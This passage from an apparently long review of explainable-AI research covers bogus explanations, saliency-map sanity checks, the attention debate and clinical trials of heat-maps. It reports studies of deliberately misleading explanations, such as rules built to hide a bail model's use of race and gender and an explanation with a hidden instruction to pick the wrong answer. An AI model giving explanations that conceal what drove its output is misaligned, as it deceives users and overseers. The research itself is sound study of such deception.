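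The comments suggest that participants came up with their own explanations for the predictions. One law student objected that test scores and class rank are imperfect guides to who will pass, although the model the student was criticizing did not exist. Three of the 83 participants partly worked out what drove the predictions, and nobody got it fully right. The experiment added several elements at a time, so it can't isolate the effect of each one. The accuracy statistics seem to have been enough to raise the racial fairness rating, but agreement rose only when the charts and similar candidates were also shown.

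### When bogus explanations failed to persuade

The Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues seems to point the other way. Eighty people heard short clips of ten old songs, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which was right only half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also read the bogus explanations.

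Plausible nonsense had no visible effect on people's answers in this experiment. Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, against ten of the 40 without. That difference of three people doesn't show that bogus explanations put people off. On average, both groups switched in about 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and the group with explanations had happened to take longer and do better before seeing any predictions. People who read the explanations nevertheless reported somewhat higher trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, though only 31 people filled in that questionnaire.

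So irrelevant material affected people's decisions in one experiment but not in the other. The experiments differed in several ways, most obviously in that the Eurovision participants had already made a decision, while participants in the bar exam study saw the model's prediction before giving any answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people who decided first were less likely to agree with an AI.

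Their own experiment suggests one reason. They asked people to predict which university students would drop out, then showed them an AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and let them reconsider. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this second step. In one task the explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those tested missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer on that task, so they had little reason to read on. Across all the tasks, people spent about half as long on the second step when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, later compared showing people the AI's suggestion before and after they made their own prediction. Lukassen and colleagues cite that work as showing that how much people say they trust an AI can differ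 from how much they rely on it.

People could also rely more on their own judgment with the songs, because most of us have some sense of whether a song is good. In a small pilot, people who watched the performances identified 84% of the winners and losers correctly. Few people have a comparable sense of whether a stranger will pass the bar exam. Two other studies support the idea that knowledge of the subject matters. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (2022) found that explanations from a medical app had little effect on trust when people already knew the disease. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that prior knowledge could make people less willing to accept misleading explanations, at least when they felt sure of their own expertise.

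It is harder to tell whether people could have checked the explanations. Listeners could compare a bogus explanation with the song, yet nobody remarked on the AI's praise for a singer's delivery it had supposedly never heard. One person noticed that the explanations contradicted each other. Checking the bar exam model's explanations would not have helped much, because every figure on the screen was correct. To catch the problem, participants would have had to ignore the figures and compare the predictions for Black men with those for everyone else, across only eight candidates.

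My own ranking isn't possible from two experiments that differ in all these ways at once.

An experiment would have to vary them one at a time, for instance by showing the bar exam display to people who had already given their own answer.

### Leaving out what matters

The worry that an explanation can mislead by omission predates today's chatbots. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) ran the first systematic study of the problem in *How do I fool you?*, using a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Law students said such a model should never use certain facts, chiefly race and gender, and should use others, chiefly earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail time and missed court appearances.

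Next they looked for simple sets of rules that would give nearly the same predictions as the model without mentioning race or gender. They measured the match by what they call fidelity:

fidelity = 1 − P(the rules and the model give different predictions)

High fidelity does not guarantee that the rules use the same facts as the model. Suppose a forbidden fact x₂ always has the same value as a permitted fact x₁. The model predicts "risky" whenever x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation uses the rule "risky whenever x₁ is at least 0". The two always give the same result, so fidelity is 1, although the explanation names a fact that the model never used. Real data rarely match so exactly, but facts such as postcode and race are often related closely enough for an explanation to replace one with the other and still have high fidelity. All the explanations in the study matched the model on more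 than 97% of cases.

Forty-one law students each saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules, with race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two facts students wanted | 10% |
| An explanation with none of those four facts | 70% |
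| An explanation with the two wanted facts, but not race or gender | 88% |

With only about ten students per group, the difference between 70% and 88% means little, but the drop to around 10% whenever race and gender appeared is far too large to dismiss. The drop occurred even though every student had been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The explanation students trusted most was decorative in a strict sense, because it named two facts that had no effect on the model's predictions.

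The students read carefully enough to reject the model when they could see what was wrong with it, and in a small follow-up where six of them could explore different explanations of the model, only one trusted it. The bar exam experiment produced a much smaller effect, but it did so without invented rules, using only correct figures and leaving out the decisive ones. *When AI Persuades* reports that people who based their trust on the explanation gave misleading explanations almost the same trust scores as honest ones.

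## Whether highlighted regions reflect what the model used

Lakkaraju and Bastani knew which facts their model ignored because they had built it. Researchers don't start with that knowledge when a network has learned to read chest X-rays from thousands of examples. To find out whether a highlighted region affected its output, they have to change the image or the network and see what happens.

### How a saliency map is made

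An image classifier calculates a score for each class it can report, such as "pneumonia". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked pixels by how much a small change in each one would change that score:

M(i, j) = |∂S / ∂I(i, j)|

I(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, and S is the class score. The fraction is the gradient, the change in the score per unit of change in that pixel. The vertical bars remove the gradient's sign and keep its size. To make the map, a program runs the image through the network to compute the score, works backwards to compute the gradients for all the pixels in one pass, and turns their sizes into colours. In a colour image, each pixel has three gradients, one per colour channel, and the program keeps the largest.

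An invented model with only three pixels makes it easier to see what the map reveals:

score = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃

Suppose the pixels have the values 1, 0 and 4, where 0 is black. The score is then 4.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient map | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × value | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fall in score if the pixel turns black (0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fall in score if the pixel turns grey (1) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

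The gradient map marks pixel 2 most strongly, although that pixel is black and adds nothing to the score. The map correctly shows that the score is most sensitive to pixel 2, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a list of what raised the score. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives each pixel's contribution compared with black. Compared with grey, pixel 2 matters most again, because the score would be 3 points lower if that pixel were grey. A popular method called integrated gradients requires the user to choose this baseline, the image used for comparison. For a linear model, its results match the last two rows exactly, one row for each baseline.

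A deep network's gradients vary from image to image, unlike those of a linear model, so each gradient map holds only for small changes to one image.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that many medical heat-maps now use. It works on the network's last convolutional layer, where a coarse grid has replaced the pixels and many detectors each respond to some pattern in every cell. Grad-CAM gives each detector a weight, which is the average gradient of the score with respect to its responses. It then adds up the weighted responses in each cell and sets negative totals to zero:

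αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S / ∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j)), summed over all detectors

Aₖ(i, j) is the response of detector k in a cell, and Z is the number of cells. Software then stretches the grid over the image. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used a network with 1,024 detectors and a grid of only 10 by 10 cells, so its maps show soft blobs rather than sharp outlines. In networks of this design, the cell values add up to the class score, apart from a fixed scale and offset, before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones. But each cell already combines information from a wide area of the image, so a red cell doesn't prove that the pixels beneath it mattered.

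### Deleting and inserting the highlighted parts

The most direct test of a map is to remove what it highlights. *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes the usual procedure. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels in order, starting with the most highlighted, and records how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. In an insertion test, the experimenter adds the same pixels to a blank canvas and records how far the probability rises. If the map is faithful, the probability should change steeply in both tests.

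Damaging any part of an image can make a model less accurate, so a test that masks highlighted regions needs a comparison with random ones. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports this comparison for a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. The model answered 83.8% of questions correctly on a benchmark of fine visual detail. Masking random regions lowered this to 77.7%, while masking an equal number of the regions ranked highest by its attention map lowered it to 36.5%.

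Deletion has weaknesses too. The result can depend on what replaces the missing pixels, as it did with black and grey in the three-pixel model. A photograph with grey holes is also unlike the images the model learned from, so the model may fail because the picture looks odd. Deletion can also miss duplicated evidence, as with the two web pages that both named Berlin as the capital. Insertion helps with duplicates because either copy alone should restore the answer.

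### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. They randomised Inception v3, a photograph classifier, in 17 stages, starting at the output end. They also tested smaller networks that recognised digits and clothing.

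| Method | How it differs from the plain gradient | Effect of scrambling the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | – | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Uses the last convolutional layer | The map changed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply by pixel values, or by their difference from a baseline | The map still looked similar, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost |
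| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero at each layer on the way back | The map hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | The map hardly changed |

Scrambling a network erases everything it learned. If a method draws nearly the same map before and after scrambling, the map can't depend on, or explain, what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", but the same outline would appear if the network had answered "lorry".

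The three-pixel model shows why some maps keep their appearance after scrambling. If its weights change from 2, −3 and 0.5 to −1, 0.5 and 2, every value in the gradient map changes, but gradient × value is still 0 for pixel 2 because that pixel is black. In a photograph, multiplying by the pixel values preserves much of the picture whatever the weights are.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

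### Later criticism of the scrambling test

The choice of similarity measure affected even the original results. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing, but on one of their measures its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those from guided backpropagation did.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the results also depend on the network's task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so maps for a trained and a random network could both reasonably highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore made pictures that each paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. The evidence consists mainly of example maps,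 but it shows that a method can fail the scrambling test on one task and pass it on another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected that the test gives noisy maps high scores. A method that produced only random speckle would get an excellent score, because two such maps have nothing in common. Scrambling the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers don't respond to a stretch of lake, a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after scrambling. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the scrambling test, but clearly better on a test that blurred the highlighted parts of the image.

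Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should depend on the model's weights. They recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two revisions to the test. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes after the whole network is scrambled, instead of comparing pairs of maps.

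### Highlighted words and the attention dispute

Text classifiers can highlight words in the same way, and many displays have used attention weights to do so. An attention layer gives each word in a text a weight and uses these weights to combine information from all the words. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If a program classifies a film review as negative and gives the word "dull" a weight of 0.7, the weight doesn't by itself show that "dull" decided the classification, though readers may assume it does.

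*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives two reasons to doubt that highlights based on attention weights show which words a model used. The weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and very different sets of weights could lead to the same prediction. Suppose a program calls a review negative and puts most of its attention weight on "dull". If it would still call the review negative with most of the weight on "the", the large weight on "dull" doesn't show that the answer depended on that word.

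Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. The existence of another set of weights is a serious objection if an explanation has to be the only possible one, but less serious if it only has to be one workable account. They also argued that a fair test must consider the whole model, because its other parts learned together with the attention weights. They proposed four tests:

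- Give every word the same weight. If the model does just as well, it didn't need attention for that task.
- Retrain the model from several random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Freeze the weights and put them into a simpler model to see whether they carry useful information.
- Train a whole new model to make the same predictions with different attention weights.

The last test sometimes produced convincing alternatives, but these did poorly when Wiegreffe and Pinter put them into the simpler model, so the original weights had captured something about the task that the alternatives had not. This result is a good reply to the claim that attention is uninformative, but it doesn't show that a highlighted word caused a particular output. Jain and Wallace's first argument also has a weakness, because gradients are an imperfect measure of what mattered. The 2023 survey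 *Explainability for Large Language Models* described the dispute as unlikely to end soon.

### Recent tests on vision-language models

The same question applies to the image regions that vision-language models attend to. *AnswerMap* (2026) compared several ways of finding the region behind an answer. Its own method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the strip contains the thing in question. Multiplying the row and column results gives a map of 64 cells. *AnswerMap* then greyed out the eight highest-scoring cells and counted how many of the model's correct answers changed.

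| How the region was chosen | Questions about text in photographs | Questions about objects |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion (covering one cell at a time) | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevancy (attention combined with gradients) | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, from the best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention did better than chance on questions about text but not on questions about objects. *AnswerMap* attributes this kind of failure to "sink" tokens, parts of the image that receive a lot of attention but are unrelated to the question. Occlusion had a built-in advantage because it is a small deletion test, and on three other models it came within a percentage point of AnswerMap. AnswerMap could also mislead a viewer when two objects match the question, because it highlights the empty places where the row of one crosses the column of the other.

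Attention maps can still be faithful. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, masking the attended regions did far more damage than masking random ones. *CAMAL* (2026) found that guiding attention during training with outlines of the relevant regions made it more faithful in deletion and insertion tests. Faithfulness seems to depend on the model, its training, and the question.

A sharp, confident-looking attention map does not indicate that the answer is correct. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of just 0.001 between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct, across 3,090 answers from three families of models. Yet masking the most attended 30% of the image lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, so those regions did affect the answers.

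### Comparing maps with experts' regions

Medical researchers often check whether a heat-map falls on the region that a radiologist marked. This tests plausibility, because the outline shows where a doctor sees disease, not which pixels the network used. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a label in the corner of the scan, because the machine that prints this label is mostly used for very sick patients. A faithful map would highlight the label and fail the check, while a program that coloured the lower lungs red in every scan would often pass.

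If a network's maps land on the marked regions much more often than shuffled maps do, the network's maps carry some information about where the disease is. But that doesn't establish that the network relied on the region in any particular scan. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, compared maps with eye-tracking data from five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as they matched one another, but even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown what the network used.

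Chapagai and colleagues tested whether plausible maps at least accompany correct findings. They trained two networks on scans from one American hospital and tested them on scans from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference region 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

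They then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. They paired every correct positive finding with every wrong one and checked which of the two had the more concentrated map. The table gives the results for the more accurate network, along with the same comparison using its confidence.

| Hospital | Correct finding had the more chest-centred map | Correct finding had the higher confidence |
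|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 48% | 65% |
| Stanford | 49% | 61% |
| Hanoi | 62% | 69% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The maps were useful only in Hanoi, and even there the model's confidence was a better guide. A warning system that combined the two, using settings from the training hospital, did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence inside the chest, so its map looks as sensible as a correct finding's map. These maps had passed the scrambling test, so passing it doesn't guarantee that a map is useful. The plausibility measure is coarse, though, because a map centred on the wrong lung would still count as plausible.

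Vision-language models can also attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* found this in several major model families, and *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where attention falls on the right object but the text gives it the wrong attribute.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, combined expert-marked regions with a causal test. They covered each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn, recorded how much the model's answer shifted, and compared the result with its attention map. For the basic version of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, the correlation was −0.10 on one set of scans and +0.06 on another, so attention had almost no consistent relation to how much each patch affected the answer. The correlation for another model, LLaVA-RAD, was +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time,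 so its map had little image use to reflect. Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in several places, which may explain part of the mismatch.

The comparison with radiologists' outlines was less decisive. Sadanandan and Behzadan used two ordinary X-ray classifiers as controls and report that both passed. Yet only 20.9% of one classifier's heat map fell inside the outlines, about the same as the best vision-language model's 21.4%.

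Radiologists' outlines are more useful when researchers cover the outlined region. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent, a specialised chest X-ray model, and compared the effect with covering a random region of the same size. On scans from Vietnam, covering the outlined region weakened the model's answer much more than covering the random one. On a second set of scans, they found no clear difference.

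## What highlighted regions do to people's judgement

Covering part of an image can reveal whether a model used it. Finding out how a highlight affects the person looking at it takes a different experiment, ideally one in which some people see an AI's predictions with highlights and others see the same predictions without them. Such experiments can test three separate claims:

- Highlights make people agree with an AI more often.
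- Highlights make people agree with more of its mistakes.
- Highlights have these effects even when the model didn't use the highlighted part.

Only the claim about unused parts concerns decorative evidence directly, and few experiments can test it.

### Believing wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 small experiments with 950 people recruited online. In one task, people saw a photograph, a prediction and a visual explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. Kim and colleagues hid the name of the predicted class so that people had to rely on the explanation, not on what they knew about birds or household objects.

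Two of the explanations were heat-maps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from BagNet, a model that predicts by adding up evidence from small patches of the image. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, matched parts of the photograph with patches from earlier images.

| Explanation | Photographs | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
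| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | Various objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | Various objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The averages convert to d-primes between about 0.04 and 0.53, so people were poor at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

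Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction when it comes with an explanation. But their study had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. People might accept about two-thirds of an AI's predictions even without an explanation. The results show that people believe many wrong predictions when they see a heat-map, but not that the heat-map is the reason.

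In another task, people saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. When the photographs showed birds and the explanations were Grad-CAM heat-maps, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time if the model had been right. If it had been wrong, they chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The heat-maps therefore gave people some information, but hardly any that helped them correct the model's mistakes.

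People still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

### Highlighted words

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, included a group without highlights. Besides the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, they had people decide whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative. Each group had about 100 people. The AI was right 84% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence, and some groups also saw highlights on the words that a method called LIME identified as most influential.

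The highlights made almost no difference to overall accuracy. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. But highlights for the predicted class made people somewhat more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because each review was either positive or negative, lower accuracy on the AI's mistakes means that people agreed with more of them.

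With book reviews, by contrast, people who saw highlights did 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. After seeing a few obvious errors, participants may have learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% in the beer task.

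Of those who mentioned using the explanations, 27% in the beer task and 32% in the book task said the highlights helped them read faster. But if a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, someone who stops at the highlighted opening will miss the complaint. In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting the words for both sides made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong predictions, but it also helped less when the AI was right.

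### Clinicians and biased models

We might expect doctors to use heat-maps better than online volunteers, because doctors know where signs of disease should appear. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

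Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with it. Jabbour and colleagues used predictions from an ordinary model for three of those six patients and from a model they had deliberately biased for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations. The accuracies in the table are the starting accuracy of 73.0% plus the reported changes.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and image explanation |
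|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model made clinicians much less accurate, and the explanations did little to correct this. Clinicians using the biased model were about two points more accurate when they saw explanations, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to +7.2 points, so the explanations may have helped moderately or done slight harm. The result gives no sign that they made clinicians follow more of the model's errors.

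These explanations were informative rather than decorative. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a model biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people, whose explanation highlighted body fat. A clinician who understood that highlight had a good reason to reject the diagnosis. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that people can fail to act on an informative explanation, which is a different problem from trusting an uninformative one.

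In another experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region said to support the diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the same condition for comparison.

| | Box around a region | Example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
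| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice when it was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

Boxes led to better diagnoses than examples when the AI's advice was right. Radiologists saw this benefit when the AI reported low confidence, and other physicians saw it when the AI reported high confidence.

When the advice was wrong, the difference in accuracy was too uncertain to interpret. If we treat every judgement as independent, the data are compatible with boxes lowering accuracy by about 11 points or raising it by about 6. The difference was clearer on a measure that combined agreement with speed. Physicians who saw boxes moved towards the AI's advice faster than those who saw examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. But every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes produce more agreement than advice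 alone.

### Newer medical evidence

Some recent trials are more favourable to explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases) was 83.8% when the AI explained its predictions and 79.1% when it did not. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement presumably came from fewer false alarms.

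In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists worked both with and without explanations. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The overall accuracy figures don't show how the dermatologists did on the cases the AI got wrong.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. Physicians trusted about half of the false AI diagnoses, and they made more false diagnoses themselves with heat-maps than with any other kind of explanation. However, each physician saw just one right and one wrong AI diagnosis for each kind of explanation, so a difficult X-ray could account for a bad result.

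*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* suggests the opposite. Participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Wrong AI predictions lowered their confidence by 0.154 on average when the tool highlighted the areas it had used, and by 0.056 when it did not. Correct predictions raised their confidence by 0.409 with highlights and 0.296 without. Useful highlights should produce this pattern, but the standard errors were large.

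Reviews of this literature find a similar mixture:

- *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. They include explanations that weren't visual.
- *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* covers seven imaging studies. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear.
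- Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, review 51 studies. Highlights and other explanations that score parts of the input often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear.

Counting studies this way gives a small, imprecise study the same weight as a large one. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias, however well designed.

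In the newer work, visual explanations seem to add a few points of accuracy in some medical tasks, which weakens the case that they are useless in medicine. The work doesn't establish that they protect doctors from an AI's mistakes, or that highlights generally make doctors accept more mistakes. The clearest evidence that highlights make people accept more mistakes still comes from the beer reviews, and the book reviews in the same set of experiments contradict it.

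### Highlights that the model didn't use

To find out whether inert highlights affect people, researchers have to know that the highlights are inert. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, made sure of this by adding deliberately bad maps to the predictions of a good model. They recruited 1,058 people online to guess the ages of people in photographs. Everyone who saw predictions got them from the same model, but the maps differed:

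- Real maps came from the model that made the predictions, and mostly marked the eyes, facial lines, nose and mouth.
- Misleading maps came from a second model, which Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs where the brightness of the background gave away the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face.
- Random maps marked a blob near the edge of the picture, chosen without any reference to its content.

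Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's prediction. A negative number in the last column means that people who saw a map stayed closer to the prediction than people who didn't.

| What people saw | Average error, in years | Change in distance from the prediction, in years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | 0 |
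| Prediction and real map | 8.0 | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) |
| Prediction and misleading map | 8.5 | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) |

Seeing the prediction helped people, but none of the maps significantly affected accuracy or trust. Chu and colleagues emphasise that faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust, which is worrying if maps are supposed to warn people about a faulty model. However, this does not show that the maps raised trust. The interval for random maps suggests that they drew people at most about 0.3 years closer to the prediction and may well have pushed them away from it, so meaningless highlights added little agreement, at least in this task.

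The results for poor predictions are similar. When both the model and the person did worse than average, random maps moved guesses about 1.4 years further from the model's prediction. When the model did badly but the person did well, the shift was about 1.0 year. Neither result was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so they are only weak evidence that random maps made people more careful with bad predictions.

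Participants noticed problems with the maps but marked them down only slightly. For how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, they gave the real maps 5.37 out of 7, the misleading maps 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. One person described the highlights as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the AI had recognised faces poorly but accepted its predictions because the ages sounded about right. People can judge age directly from a photograph, so they had little need for the map.

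Even the real maps may not have been very faithful. Chu and colleagues used integrated gradients but discarded the signs of the values, and the signs were what had changed in these maps when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network. The experiment may therefore have compared maps that differed more in plausibility than in faithfulness.

A bigger limitation is that random blobs are poor imitations of decorative evidence. A decorative highlight in a real product would probably fall on the face, the lung or the sentence where people expect evidence. The experiment tested inert highlights that looked wrong, and people might react differently to equally inert ones in plausible places.

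Appearance affects what people say about a map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), people gave an ordinary model's maps an average trust rating of 2.02, and gave 3.14 to the cleaner maps of a model trained to produce smoother ones. Many complained that the ordinary maps were noisy. The maps came from different models, so preferring the cleaner ones wasn't necessarily a mistake. People's ratings of a map also may not affect their confidence in the prediction beside it. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and how well its heat-map fell on the object.

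Two of the experiments described earlier used highlights that looked right but were inert. For some of Bansal and colleagues' groups, a researcher, rather than the AI, picked phrases from each review because they sounded convincing. More people found these highlights useful than found the AI's own useful (53% to 38% for beer reviews, 50% to 40% for book reviews), but people were about equally accurate with either kind. This isn't a clean test of whether inert highlights make people accept the AI's mistakes, because the display also marked a phrase for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure, which happened on seven of the eight reviews it got wrong.

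The boxes in the chest X-ray experiment were also unconnected to any model. The AI was simulated, and three radiologists had prepared its explanations by hand. Physicians moved quickly towards wrong advice when a box accompanied it, but the comparison group saw example X-rays that had no connection to a model either. The result suggests that a plausible box can be more persuasive than a plausible example, but leaves open whether it is more persuasive than no explanation.

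In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list three earlier studies in which incorrect explanations raised trust and two in which nonsensical or inaccurate ones could lower it. For their own experiment, they simulated the data and the AI, so they knew exactly which part of each line chart the AI's decision depended on. They showed 200 people highlights that overlapped with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants tried to predict the AI's decisions on 20 more.

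People predicted the AI's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, with no further drop between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. People's own ratings matched how well they predicted the AI only when the highlights were fully correct. The experiment measured understanding, not trust, but it shows that researchers can precisely control how faithful highlights are instead of assuming they are faithful.

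A good test of inert highlights would show three groups the same predictions, including many wrong ones. The first group would see only the predictions, the second would also see highlights on the parts of the input the model used, and the third would see equally plausible highlights on parts it did not use. If the third group accepted more wrong predictions than the first, the inert highlights would have caused the extra errors.

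Comparing used highlights with unused ones is not enough, because equal agreement could mean that both raise trust or that neither does. The unused highlights are also necessary. Many experiments only compare ordinary heat-maps with no heat-maps, and never check whether covering the red areas would change the output. Even if such an experiment found a large rise in agreement with errors, the highlights responsible might have been faithful, so the result would not show whether unused highlights raise trust.

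## Whether an answer was based on the sources it cites

Researchers can test citations much as they test highlights, by editing the cited passage the way they would grey out part of a photograph. Citations, though, also have a formal definition to test against.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The system retrieved the cited document and gave it to the model.
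- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

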